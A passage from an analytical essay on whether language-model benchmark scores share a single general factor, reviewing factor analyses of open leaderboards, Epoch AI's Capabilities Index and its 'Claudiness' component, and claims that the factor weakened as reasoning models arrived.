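In this formula, n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. The curve is halfway between guessing and a perfect score when log n equals β, and α sets how steeply it rises. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. Kearns then subtracted the curves from the scores and correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

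So model size explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains without size. If size were the only thing the subtasks shared, the correlation between two of them would be the product of their correlations with size, as in Spearman's one-factor model. To produce an average correlation of 0.64, size would have to explain about 64% of the variance in a typical subtask, but it explains less than that in every subtask.

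Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is an illusory proxy for size. He starts from an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. One factor accounts for 72% of the communal variance (the variance that the subtasks share) and has the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Size explains a large share of the differences between models on this factor, 47%, but more than half remains unexplained.

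The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, changes the ordinary analysis in two ways. The first is to make size a cause of the capabilities. An ordinary factor model doesn't specify what the capabilities depend on. Here, each capability is

capability = w log n + remainder

with a separate w for each capability. Size can then affect a score only through a capability, and two models of the same size can still differ in what they can do.

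Kearns's second change is to replace each score b with log[(b − c)/(1 − b)], up to a shift and a change of scale, where c is the score expected from guessing. This turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line and makes the last few points before a perfect score count for more. On a four-option test, where c is 0.25, a rise from 0.625 to 0.725 becomes a gain of 0.55, and a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 becomes a gain of 1.25.

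With both changes, three factors replace the 72% factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. The first loads on simple counting and parsing tasks and begins to rise in quite small models. The second loads on sarcasm and everyday causal judgment and rises at larger model sizes. The third loads on tracking changes over many steps and is mostly present in the largest models.

The general factor splits almost entirely because of the transformation of the scores, not the size term. Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without a size term and got nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The analysis allows the factors to correlate, and all three rise with size, so there may well be a general factor above them, as there may be above the three that Burnell and colleagues found. The three factors may also represent tasks at three levels of difficulty on a single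 ability, since they differ clearly in the size at which models start to succeed.

Kearns also tested prediction on each of the 19 subtasks in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, setting the weights from the weakest 80% of results on the remaining subtask, and predicting the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about the timing of events. The roughly threefold gap in error between size alone and the structured model is more informative. If measured capabilities were merely a stand-in for parameter count, they should not predict so much better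 than parameter count does.

### Six structures for the same answers

Analyses of the leaderboard's first version have found different numbers of factors. *metabench*, a project that cut six benchmarks to under 3% of their original length, found a single common factor that correlated at 0.94 with the total score across more than 5,000 models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applied a different factor model to the same collection of answers and reported three factors, for quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to misconceptions. It used varimax rotation, which tends to hide a general factor, so the two results don't really conflict.

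In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the rival structures directly, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models to the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's second version. The six are BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the hardest problems from the MATH competition set, IFEval (checkable instructions) and MuSR (informal reasoning over several steps). Together they have about 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the researchers drew hundreds of small random sets of questions and fitted six structures to each.

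| Structure | Assumption | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark abilities, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
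| Bifactor | A general factor and six narrow ones, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the narrow factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers it was not fitted to. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

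Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it does well on both measures. Independent factors can't explain why benchmarks correlate, but they predict equally well, since a model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to its next one. A single general factor predicts somewhat worse, though 0.90 is still high for one number. The hierarchy does nearly as well as the bifactor structure on both measures, but other measures of fit favour the bifactor structure. However, bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human testing, and Hardy and colleagues point out that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

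The correlated bifactor structure has 15 extra parameters, one for each pair of narrow factors. These can fit accidental patterns in the sampled questions that don't recur in new answers. To test this, Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted everything. With the random labels, the correlated version had a misfit of 0.049, the same as the ordinary bifactor structure with the correct labels. Much of its good fit therefore comes from flexibility. Still, 15 parameters seem too few to explain a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.77 when the data cover thousands of models. AUC drops just as far for the other structure with free correlations, so part of the problem may be that such correlations are hard to estimate from small sets of questions.

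None of the six structures is fully adequate. Even in the best ones, some pairs of questions are more closely related than the factors can explain, possibly because of shared answer formats or other features of the tests that have little to do with ability.

### What size changes and what tuning changes

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor in the bifactor structure depends on a model's size and how developers tuned it. The table shows the effects of a tenfold increase in parameters and of having a chat template, the fixed format that marks the turns of a conversation and usually indicates instruction tuning. Each effect is in units of that factor's own scale.

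| Factor | Tenfold size | Reliability | Chat template | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

Reliability here is β²/(β² + τ²), where β is the effect and τ² is its variance from one draw of questions to the next. A value of 0.97 means that the estimate of 1.05 is stable, with a standard deviation of only about 0.18 between draws, not that size explains 97% of the general factor. The MMLU-Pro effect of 0.52 is much less certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, though it would make sense for larger models to store more facts. Size makes little or no dependable difference to the other narrow factors. Larger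 models score higher on GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard almost entirely because the general factor rises with size.

Tuning follows a different pattern. Models with a chat template score very much higher on the instruction-following factor and slightly lower on the general factor. They also score lower on MuSR, which Hardy and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. The trade-off is only a possibility because the MuSR loss varies between draws by about as much as the loss itself.

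On the general factor, chat models get −1.05, models tuned for a specific field −1.16, models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text) −1.51, and models with no tuning at all −1.19. Since even untuned models get a negative number, these must be differences from some category of models left out of the regression, and the negative signs aren't evidence that tuning damages general ability. Compared with untuned models, chat models are 0.14 higher, field-specific models are about the same, and only models with continued pretraining are lower, by 0.32. Developers also choose which models to tune and how, so none of these differences shows by itself what tuning causes.

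Tuning can raise some scores without raising the general factor, so the leaderboard's average and the general factor can rank models differently. The two rankings agree quite well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but differ sharply at the top. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% is still in the top 1% when Hardy and colleagues rank by the general factor. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there, as do 64% of those in the bottom 1%. Scores near the top are probably close together, so small gains on one or two benchmarks can move a model past many others. A single number therefore separates strong models from weak ones fairly reliably, but it is a poor way to decide which of the strongest is ahead.

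### Four thousand models, far fewer independent ones

The leaderboard lists many fine-tuned versions of the same base models. It also lists merges, which combine the parameters of several fine-tuned models, and compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely. Hardy and colleagues sorted the submissions into 119 combinations of architecture and generation, and into only 54 broader families.

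A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If N models fall into groups of m, and models in the same group correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Suppose 4,000 models come from 100 base models, with 40 versions of each, and versions of the same base correlate at 0.9. The 4,000 rows are then worth about 111 independent models.

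This affects the number of factors more than the strength of the first one. With 19 tests, the largest eigenvalue in random data is about 1.1 for 4,395 independent models and about 2 for 111. Parallel analysis on the full leaderboard uses the lower value as its threshold, so it may keep factors that only describe quirks of a few popular families. The fourth and fifth factors Kearns kept, which explain very little, could easily be of this kind. The general factor looks safer, since Ilić and Gignac still found a strong one after filtering out near-duplicate models.

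Hardy and colleagues deal with the problem by giving each contributor a separate effect on every factor. Contributors account for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as architecture. This correction accounts for the similarity among one contributor's many versions of a model, but it can miss the similarity between models that different contributors fine-tuned from the same base.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controls for the base model, treating it as a common cause of all the capabilities of the models derived from it, and then looks for causal links among those capabilities. Across more than 1,500 leaderboard models, it finds three dimensions linked in a causal chain, from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematical reasoning. In such a chain,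 improving general problem-solving would also improve the other two, while improving only mathematics would leave the others unchanged.

The links are better supported than the direction of the arrows. The method assumes that effects are linear and that controlling for the base model removes the important common causes. If a developer tuned carefully for both instruction following and mathematics, the two would be linked without either causing the other. The link from instruction following to mathematics is consistent with the positive effect of chat templates on the MATH factor in the table, but a model that follows instructions may simply be more likely to give its answer in the format the grader expects.

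### Whether size is a confounder

In the studies that measure it most directly, model size explains between a quarter and a half of the variance in the general factor. Kearns found 47%, and Ilić and Gignac found 25% in their filtered set. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with log size, which corresponds to 49%. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% to size, but that is a share of all score variation rather than of the general factor, and it includes differences in how much size helps across benchmarks and contributors. A common effect of size accounts for only about 14% of the variance, or 26% once they set aside differences in benchmark difficulty.

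Whether to subtract the part due to model size depends on what the general factor is for. Suppose a school tests all its pupils, aged six to twelve, in arithmetic, spelling and map reading. Older children do better on everything, so a strong general factor appears, and it weakens if the school compares only children of the same age. The school should make that narrower comparison if it wants to know whether skill in arithmetic helps with spelling, because otherwise age creates a link between the two. But if it wants to know which children can follow a written recipe, it should leave the effect of age in, because the older children's advantage is real even though it comes from being older.

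Size is a confounder in the first sense because two abilities with entirely separate mechanisms would correlate if both improved with more parameters, and this correlation would be no evidence about whether improving one improves the other. It is not a confounder when the aim is to measure what a model can do. In the structured capabilities model, size is a cause of capability, so subtracting the effect of size also subtracts real capability. A 70-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model would both score zero after the adjustment if each did exactly as well as expected for its size.

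Even for the first purpose, subtracting parameter count removes the effect of scale only imperfectly. Ruan and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so two models with equal parameter counts can differ greatly in compute if one was trained on much more text. The average correlation of 0.48 that remained in the BIG-Bench Hard scores may therefore still owe a good deal to scale. It may also reflect release date, since later models of a given size tend to be better. This makes it an uncertain estimate of how closely abilities would be correlated if scale were held constant.

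The tuning results are better evidence that abilities can vary separately. After adjusting for size, the instruction-following factor differs by 1.82 between models with and without a chat template, while the general factor barely differs. Among the models on this leaderboard, the general factor mostly reflects a model's size and how well its developer trained it, but one ability can still be far above or below what the general factor predicts. Outsiders cannot repeat the size adjustment on the leading companies' newest models, because those companies generally do not publish parameter counts or training compute.

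## Epoch AI's single capability index and what it leaves out

Researchers can compare the leading companies' newest models by their benchmark scores, even without parameter counts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version. The index assumes that capability has one dimension and doesn't test this assumption, so evidence of further dimensions has to come from the scores that the single number predicts badly.

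### How the index links benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. Weak models score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models score near 100% on an easy one, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put all models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

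expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise quickly around that point, so the benchmark separates models of similar capability well near that point but gives little information about models far above or below it.

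Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, while ARC-AGI consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI 2.

| Model's capability | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
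| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. According to the table, A has a capability of 150 and B has 140. The two can be compared without a shared test because other models have taken both benchmarks, and their scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. In practice, Epoch would include neither model, because it requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

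Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared prediction errors. The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The current version uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

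The table shows selected values from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
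| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top four models score within 1.5 points of each other, but each score has an uncertainty interval about six points wide, so a single number cannot reliably rank them. The same was true of the open leaderboard. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, six points is about five months of progress.

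### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues say that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number". They used one because doing so was the simplest version of the method, and they wanted to see whether it gave sensible results.

Epoch's formula, which gives each model a single capability number, explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The number also predicted a measure outside the benchmark data, the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR estimates for each model. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a person needs for it, beyond which the model's success rate falls below a set level. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that horizon, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. This is good evidence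 that averaging over many benchmarks removes a lot of noise, but weaker evidence for a single ability, because capability and time horizon both rise steadily with release date.

Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which implies a capability of 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which implies 140. Least squares gives an estimate of about 142, closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark and so has more influence. At 142, the formula predicts 43% on WeirdML, which is 16 points too low, and 32% on ARC-AGI, which is 7 points too high. Someone who sees only the 142 cannot tell this model from one that is equally good at both.

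These prediction errors follow a pattern by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

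The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, randomly leaving out some benchmarks each time, and the estimated rate of progress hardly changed. But random removal keeps roughly the same mix of subjects, and they think the full collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new questions. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

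The spacing of the scale is less certain than the order of models on it. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing depends on the shape of the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. On the ARC-AGI curve, going from 50% to 75% takes about 5 points of capability, and going from 75% to 95% takes about 9. On a straight line, the second rise would take fewer points than the first, because it is 20 percentage points rather than 25. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the scores give little reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

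### The component named after Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in November 2025, reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, well below the 85% and 66% in Ilić's two studies and similar to the share *g* explains in human tests. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

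A second component was borderline under parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second had these main weights:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
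| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Predict physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and difficult mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest all came from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component doesn't simply track general capability.

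Filling in missing scores can make a chance pattern look firmer than it is. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, but most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. Epoch kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, then filled each remaining gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Suppose only 12 models have taken a benchmark, and the method fills in scores for 40 others. The column then has 52 entries, but all of them come from 12 results. Chance correlations between unrelated benchmarks are typically around 0.30 with 12 models and 0.14 with 52. If the parallel analysis compares the filled-in table with complete random data of the same shape, its threshold for accepting a component is too low. A fair comparison would delete the same entries from the random data and fill them in the same way.

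Filling in missing scores can also exaggerate differences between developers. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so one Claude model's unusual result on a computer-use benchmark can affect the scores filled in for the others. Six of the seven benchmarks that define the second component are not among those listed as having the largest weights on the first. They may measure something different, or it may be that few models have taken them. The analysis alone is therefore weak evidence for a second dimension. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by researchers who measure models on many separate ability scales, cites it as having uncovered two latent capabilities, a stronger claim than a borderline component justifies.

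Later evidence, which doesn't depend on filled-in scores, supports part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares these indices across the Claude models. Most generations, including recent ones, were better at software engineering than their general index implied. They were worse at mathematics than it implied, although that gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

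Anthropic's models have stayed strong in software engineering for several generations, which would be unlikely if missing data explained the result. Their weakness in mathematics looks more like a result of Anthropic's priorities, which it can change. Epoch scales its mathematics and software engineering indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they don't show which field is improving faster over the long run.

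A third domain index covers cybersecurity. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for it because the general index contains almost none on the subject. A model's general ECI is therefore evidence of its hacking ability only to the extent that hacking correlates with other skills.

### Correlations across years

In a later analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order models, regardless of the gaps between the models' scores. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so sharing a subject makes surprisingly little difference to how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree.

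Epoch AI warns, however, that release date raises these correlations, especially when the data are sparse and cover a long period. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a long-text benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement with other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also share very few models, since Epoch required only five in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

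The two analyses probably give such different impressions partly because they used different benchmarks. If all 15 benchmarks in the correlation analysis correlated at 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the variance, but Epoch's component analysis found only half. The 15 benchmarks are those with the most models in common, while the component analysis left out benchmarks created before 2023 and included several on video and computer use. The two analyses also used different kinds of correlation, so the comparison is rough, but the general factor seems weaker in the more recent and varied set.

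### Four axes and a human comparison

The case for more dimensions is much clearer when people take the same tests as models. Most people score very well on ARC-AGI and the visual physics test but close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four abilities per test-taker and added nine levels of human skill, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, and converts the result to a score using the same S-shaped curve, which now starts at the score that guessing would give. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

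They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

- fluid intelligence (the ARC-AGI puzzles and the visual physics test)
- scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA, FrontierMath, and tests of chemistry and biology knowledge)
- agentic capabilities (long software and freelance tasks)
- "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks).

The gain from extra axes was measured by summing the log probabilities that each version gave to scores left out of the fit. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 on this measure, with a standard error of 33. Three axes fell only about 190 short of four, so most of the improvement came from the second and third axes.

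That is a large gain, but the comparison favours the extra axes because it included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single index of AI models was never meant to handle. It shows that people and models differ in more than one way, but it doesn't show that models differ from each other in four ways. The last axis may not be an ability. The benchmarks that define it most purely have no results from models later than mid-2024, so it could partly reflect the period when developers still used those tests.

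The data are also sparse, with entries in only 6% of the table. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that more expert human groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. All ten runs then produced the same axes, but they still placed people differently. The best models of August 2026 were above the average person in fluid intelligence in six runs and below in the other four. On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group. A single index would average the positions on these two axes into one.

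### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the difference between models. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once, and the scores rise together.

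Release date alone can produce a strong general factor, even when skills are unrelated. Suppose developers improve ten unrelated skills by one unit a year each, and models released on the same day differ independently in every skill, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Any two skills would correlate at 0.84 among models spread evenly over four years, but at only 0.25 among models spread evenly over one year. An index built on the four-year data would predict scores well, even though no skill helps with any other.

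AI history includes both narrow systems and more general ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, developers trained language models to predict the next word of web text, and these models outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks without being trained for those tasks. This was real generalisation, at least across tasks involving text.

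Ho and colleagues designed a test to detect developers who tune their models to particular benchmarks, but it also bears on whether generality is one dimension or many. They compared nine benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score with ten for which none had. If developers had to work on each improvement separately, models might be expected to look weaker on the second group. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, on the paper's original scale. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, so the difference amounts to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

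The test could easily miss an effect, so this result is weaker evidence for the deep world than it first appears. If all models did worse on the unreported benchmarks by the same amount, the method would treat those benchmarks as harder and leave the capability estimates unchanged. An unreported benchmark may also closely resemble something that developers train for. WeirdML, for example, is on the unreported list but consists of programming tasks.

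The Claude pattern suggests the opposite. Anthropic put a lot of effort into agentic coding, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which shouldn't happen if there were only one ability to improve. Epoch treats this as only a little evidence for the contingent world, and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be potentially stronger evidence. Companies now buy practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if general training already produced the same skills. But they might also buy them because practice in one industry carries over to others, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

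Skills probably carry over well between similar tasks and poorly between distant ones. How far they carry over matters for forecasting. If they didn't carry over at all, models would keep improving across the board only as long as developers could afford to work on every skill, and an ability that nobody funded would not improve.

Epoch suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than those on which they do well, which creates a selection effect. The models tested would have to come from a short period, to limit the effect of release date.

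A more direct test would change one ability and measure the others. A developer could train a copy of a model further on agentic coding alone, then compare it with the original on mathematics, vision and some obscure task. The copy would improve on all three in the deep world, but only on coding in the contingent world. Developers have the intermediate model versions this requires, and outsiders could try it on models with downloadable weights.

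## Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Most studies of the general factor pool models from several years and report one percentage for its strength. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer tracks the factor over time. He concludes that it strengthened until early 2024, while developers were all building larger versions of much the same design, and then weakened as they began to specialise. The lowest figure comes from the period of the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

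He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports. Only 246 of the 546 possible scores were available, so the main results come from two smaller sets of models with complete scores. One set has 22 models with scores on MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The other has the 19 of these that also have a score on GPQA Diamond.

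### Four periods and 22 models

Krakauer divided the 22 models into four periods and analysed each separately. The last column below, added for comparison, gives roughly the share that the first component would take on average if the scores were random numbers.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Share from random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | 3 | 79% | 72% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 47% |
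| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 49% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 63% |

With very few models, any first component looks strong. Two models always give 100%, because a straight line passes through any two points. Three models give at most two non-zero components and four give at most three, however many tests they take. The 64% in the last period is almost exactly what four unrelated tests would give. It could reflect separate abilities, scores squeezed near the maximum, or one unusual model, and four models are too few to tell which. The 79% in the first period is nearly as uninformative, so the table is also weak evidence for the rise.

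Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the last period, well above the Kaiser threshold of one, but this number is on the wrong scale. The first eigenvalue is 1.8 times as large, or about 3.4, so the two add up to about 5.3, while the eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4. The calculation probably standardised the scores using a divisor of 4 (the number of models) and then computed variances using a divisor of 3, which would inflate every eigenvalue by a third without changing the percentages. On the correct scale the second eigenvalue is 1.41, which is unremarkable because three components that share a total of 4 average 1.33. Krakauer calls the second dimension only suggestive and notes that he could not apply parallel analysis to four models.

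The better evidence for a fall is the drop from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods. On the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period, it drops from 92% to 77%. These first components are all clearly stronger than chance. But reasoning models can't explain this drop, because o1 and DeepSeek R1 both belong to the last period. Krakauer's other explanations, such as extra training on code and designs that activate only part of the network for each word, fit the dates better.

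The drop may also be due to which models happen to be in each group. By the earlier eigenvalue formula, shares of 92% and 77% on five tests correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. With seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.89, and from −0.08 to 0.95 for one of 0.72. Averaging ten correlations narrows these intervals only somewhat, because all ten come from the same seven models.

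Krakauer argues that steady improvement over time can't explain the drop, since models from the same six-month period came out at nearly the same time. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and scores on MATH were rising by about 34 percentage points a year. Models in the longer period probably differed more in overall capability, which by itself raises correlations. If the spread of general ability in the later period was 55% of the earlier spread, and the variance specific to each test stayed the same, the average correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.72 without any specialisation.

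An older paper, *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), instead reports stronger correlations between abilities in larger models. It is even weaker evidence about a trend, because each of its three size groups contained only two or three models.

### Adding models in order of release

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the analysis at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. The second component grew from 3.1% to 3.9%. These figures alone suggest that little changed.

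The general factor could still have weakened, though, because the accumulated set always includes the weak early models, and the gap between them and later models dominates every correlation. Recent models could have become quite specialised without changing the overall result much. A statistical test does find a break in the series in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But each step reuses all the models from the step before, and the test compares the real sequence with random orderings of the models. As Krakauer acknowledges, it can't separate a change in structure from the general upward trend.

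Krakauer reports that effective dimensionality for the five-benchmark set rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered, but the 1.9 conflicts with the paper's other figures. A value of 1.9 requires the first component to hold less than 73% of the variance, yet for the complete set he reports 90% and, elsewhere, an effective dimensionality of 1.23. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier version of the data with fewer GPQA scores.

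The first component might also keep its share of the variance while the weights of the tests change. To check this, Krakauer measured the angle between the component's weights before and after adding each model. The angle never exceeded 0.57 degrees with four benchmarks, but with five it reached 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added. He calls this shift "the Great Rotation" and connects it to models that hand work to tools such as code interpreters.

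A rotation of 6.4 degrees is very small in practice, because overall scores calculated with the old and new weights would correlate above 0.999 and rank the models almost identically. The rotation also depends heavily on DeepSeek V3, which is an ordinary chat model, not a reasoning model like R1. Removing it from the complete set turns the component by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees for removing any one model. Since the benchmarks were designed for models without tools, their scores can't show whether models had begun to rely on tools.

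### What remains after removing the first component

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The two pairs that stood out as positive were MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59), which he calls a reasoning cluster, and GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which he calls an execution cluster. Correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He reads the negative values as trade-offs between abilities.

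Most of that negativity follows from the subtraction. When the first component weights all tests about equally, removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders for each model must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. If the remainders all have variance σ² and average covariance c, the variance of their sum is

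5σ² + 20c = 0

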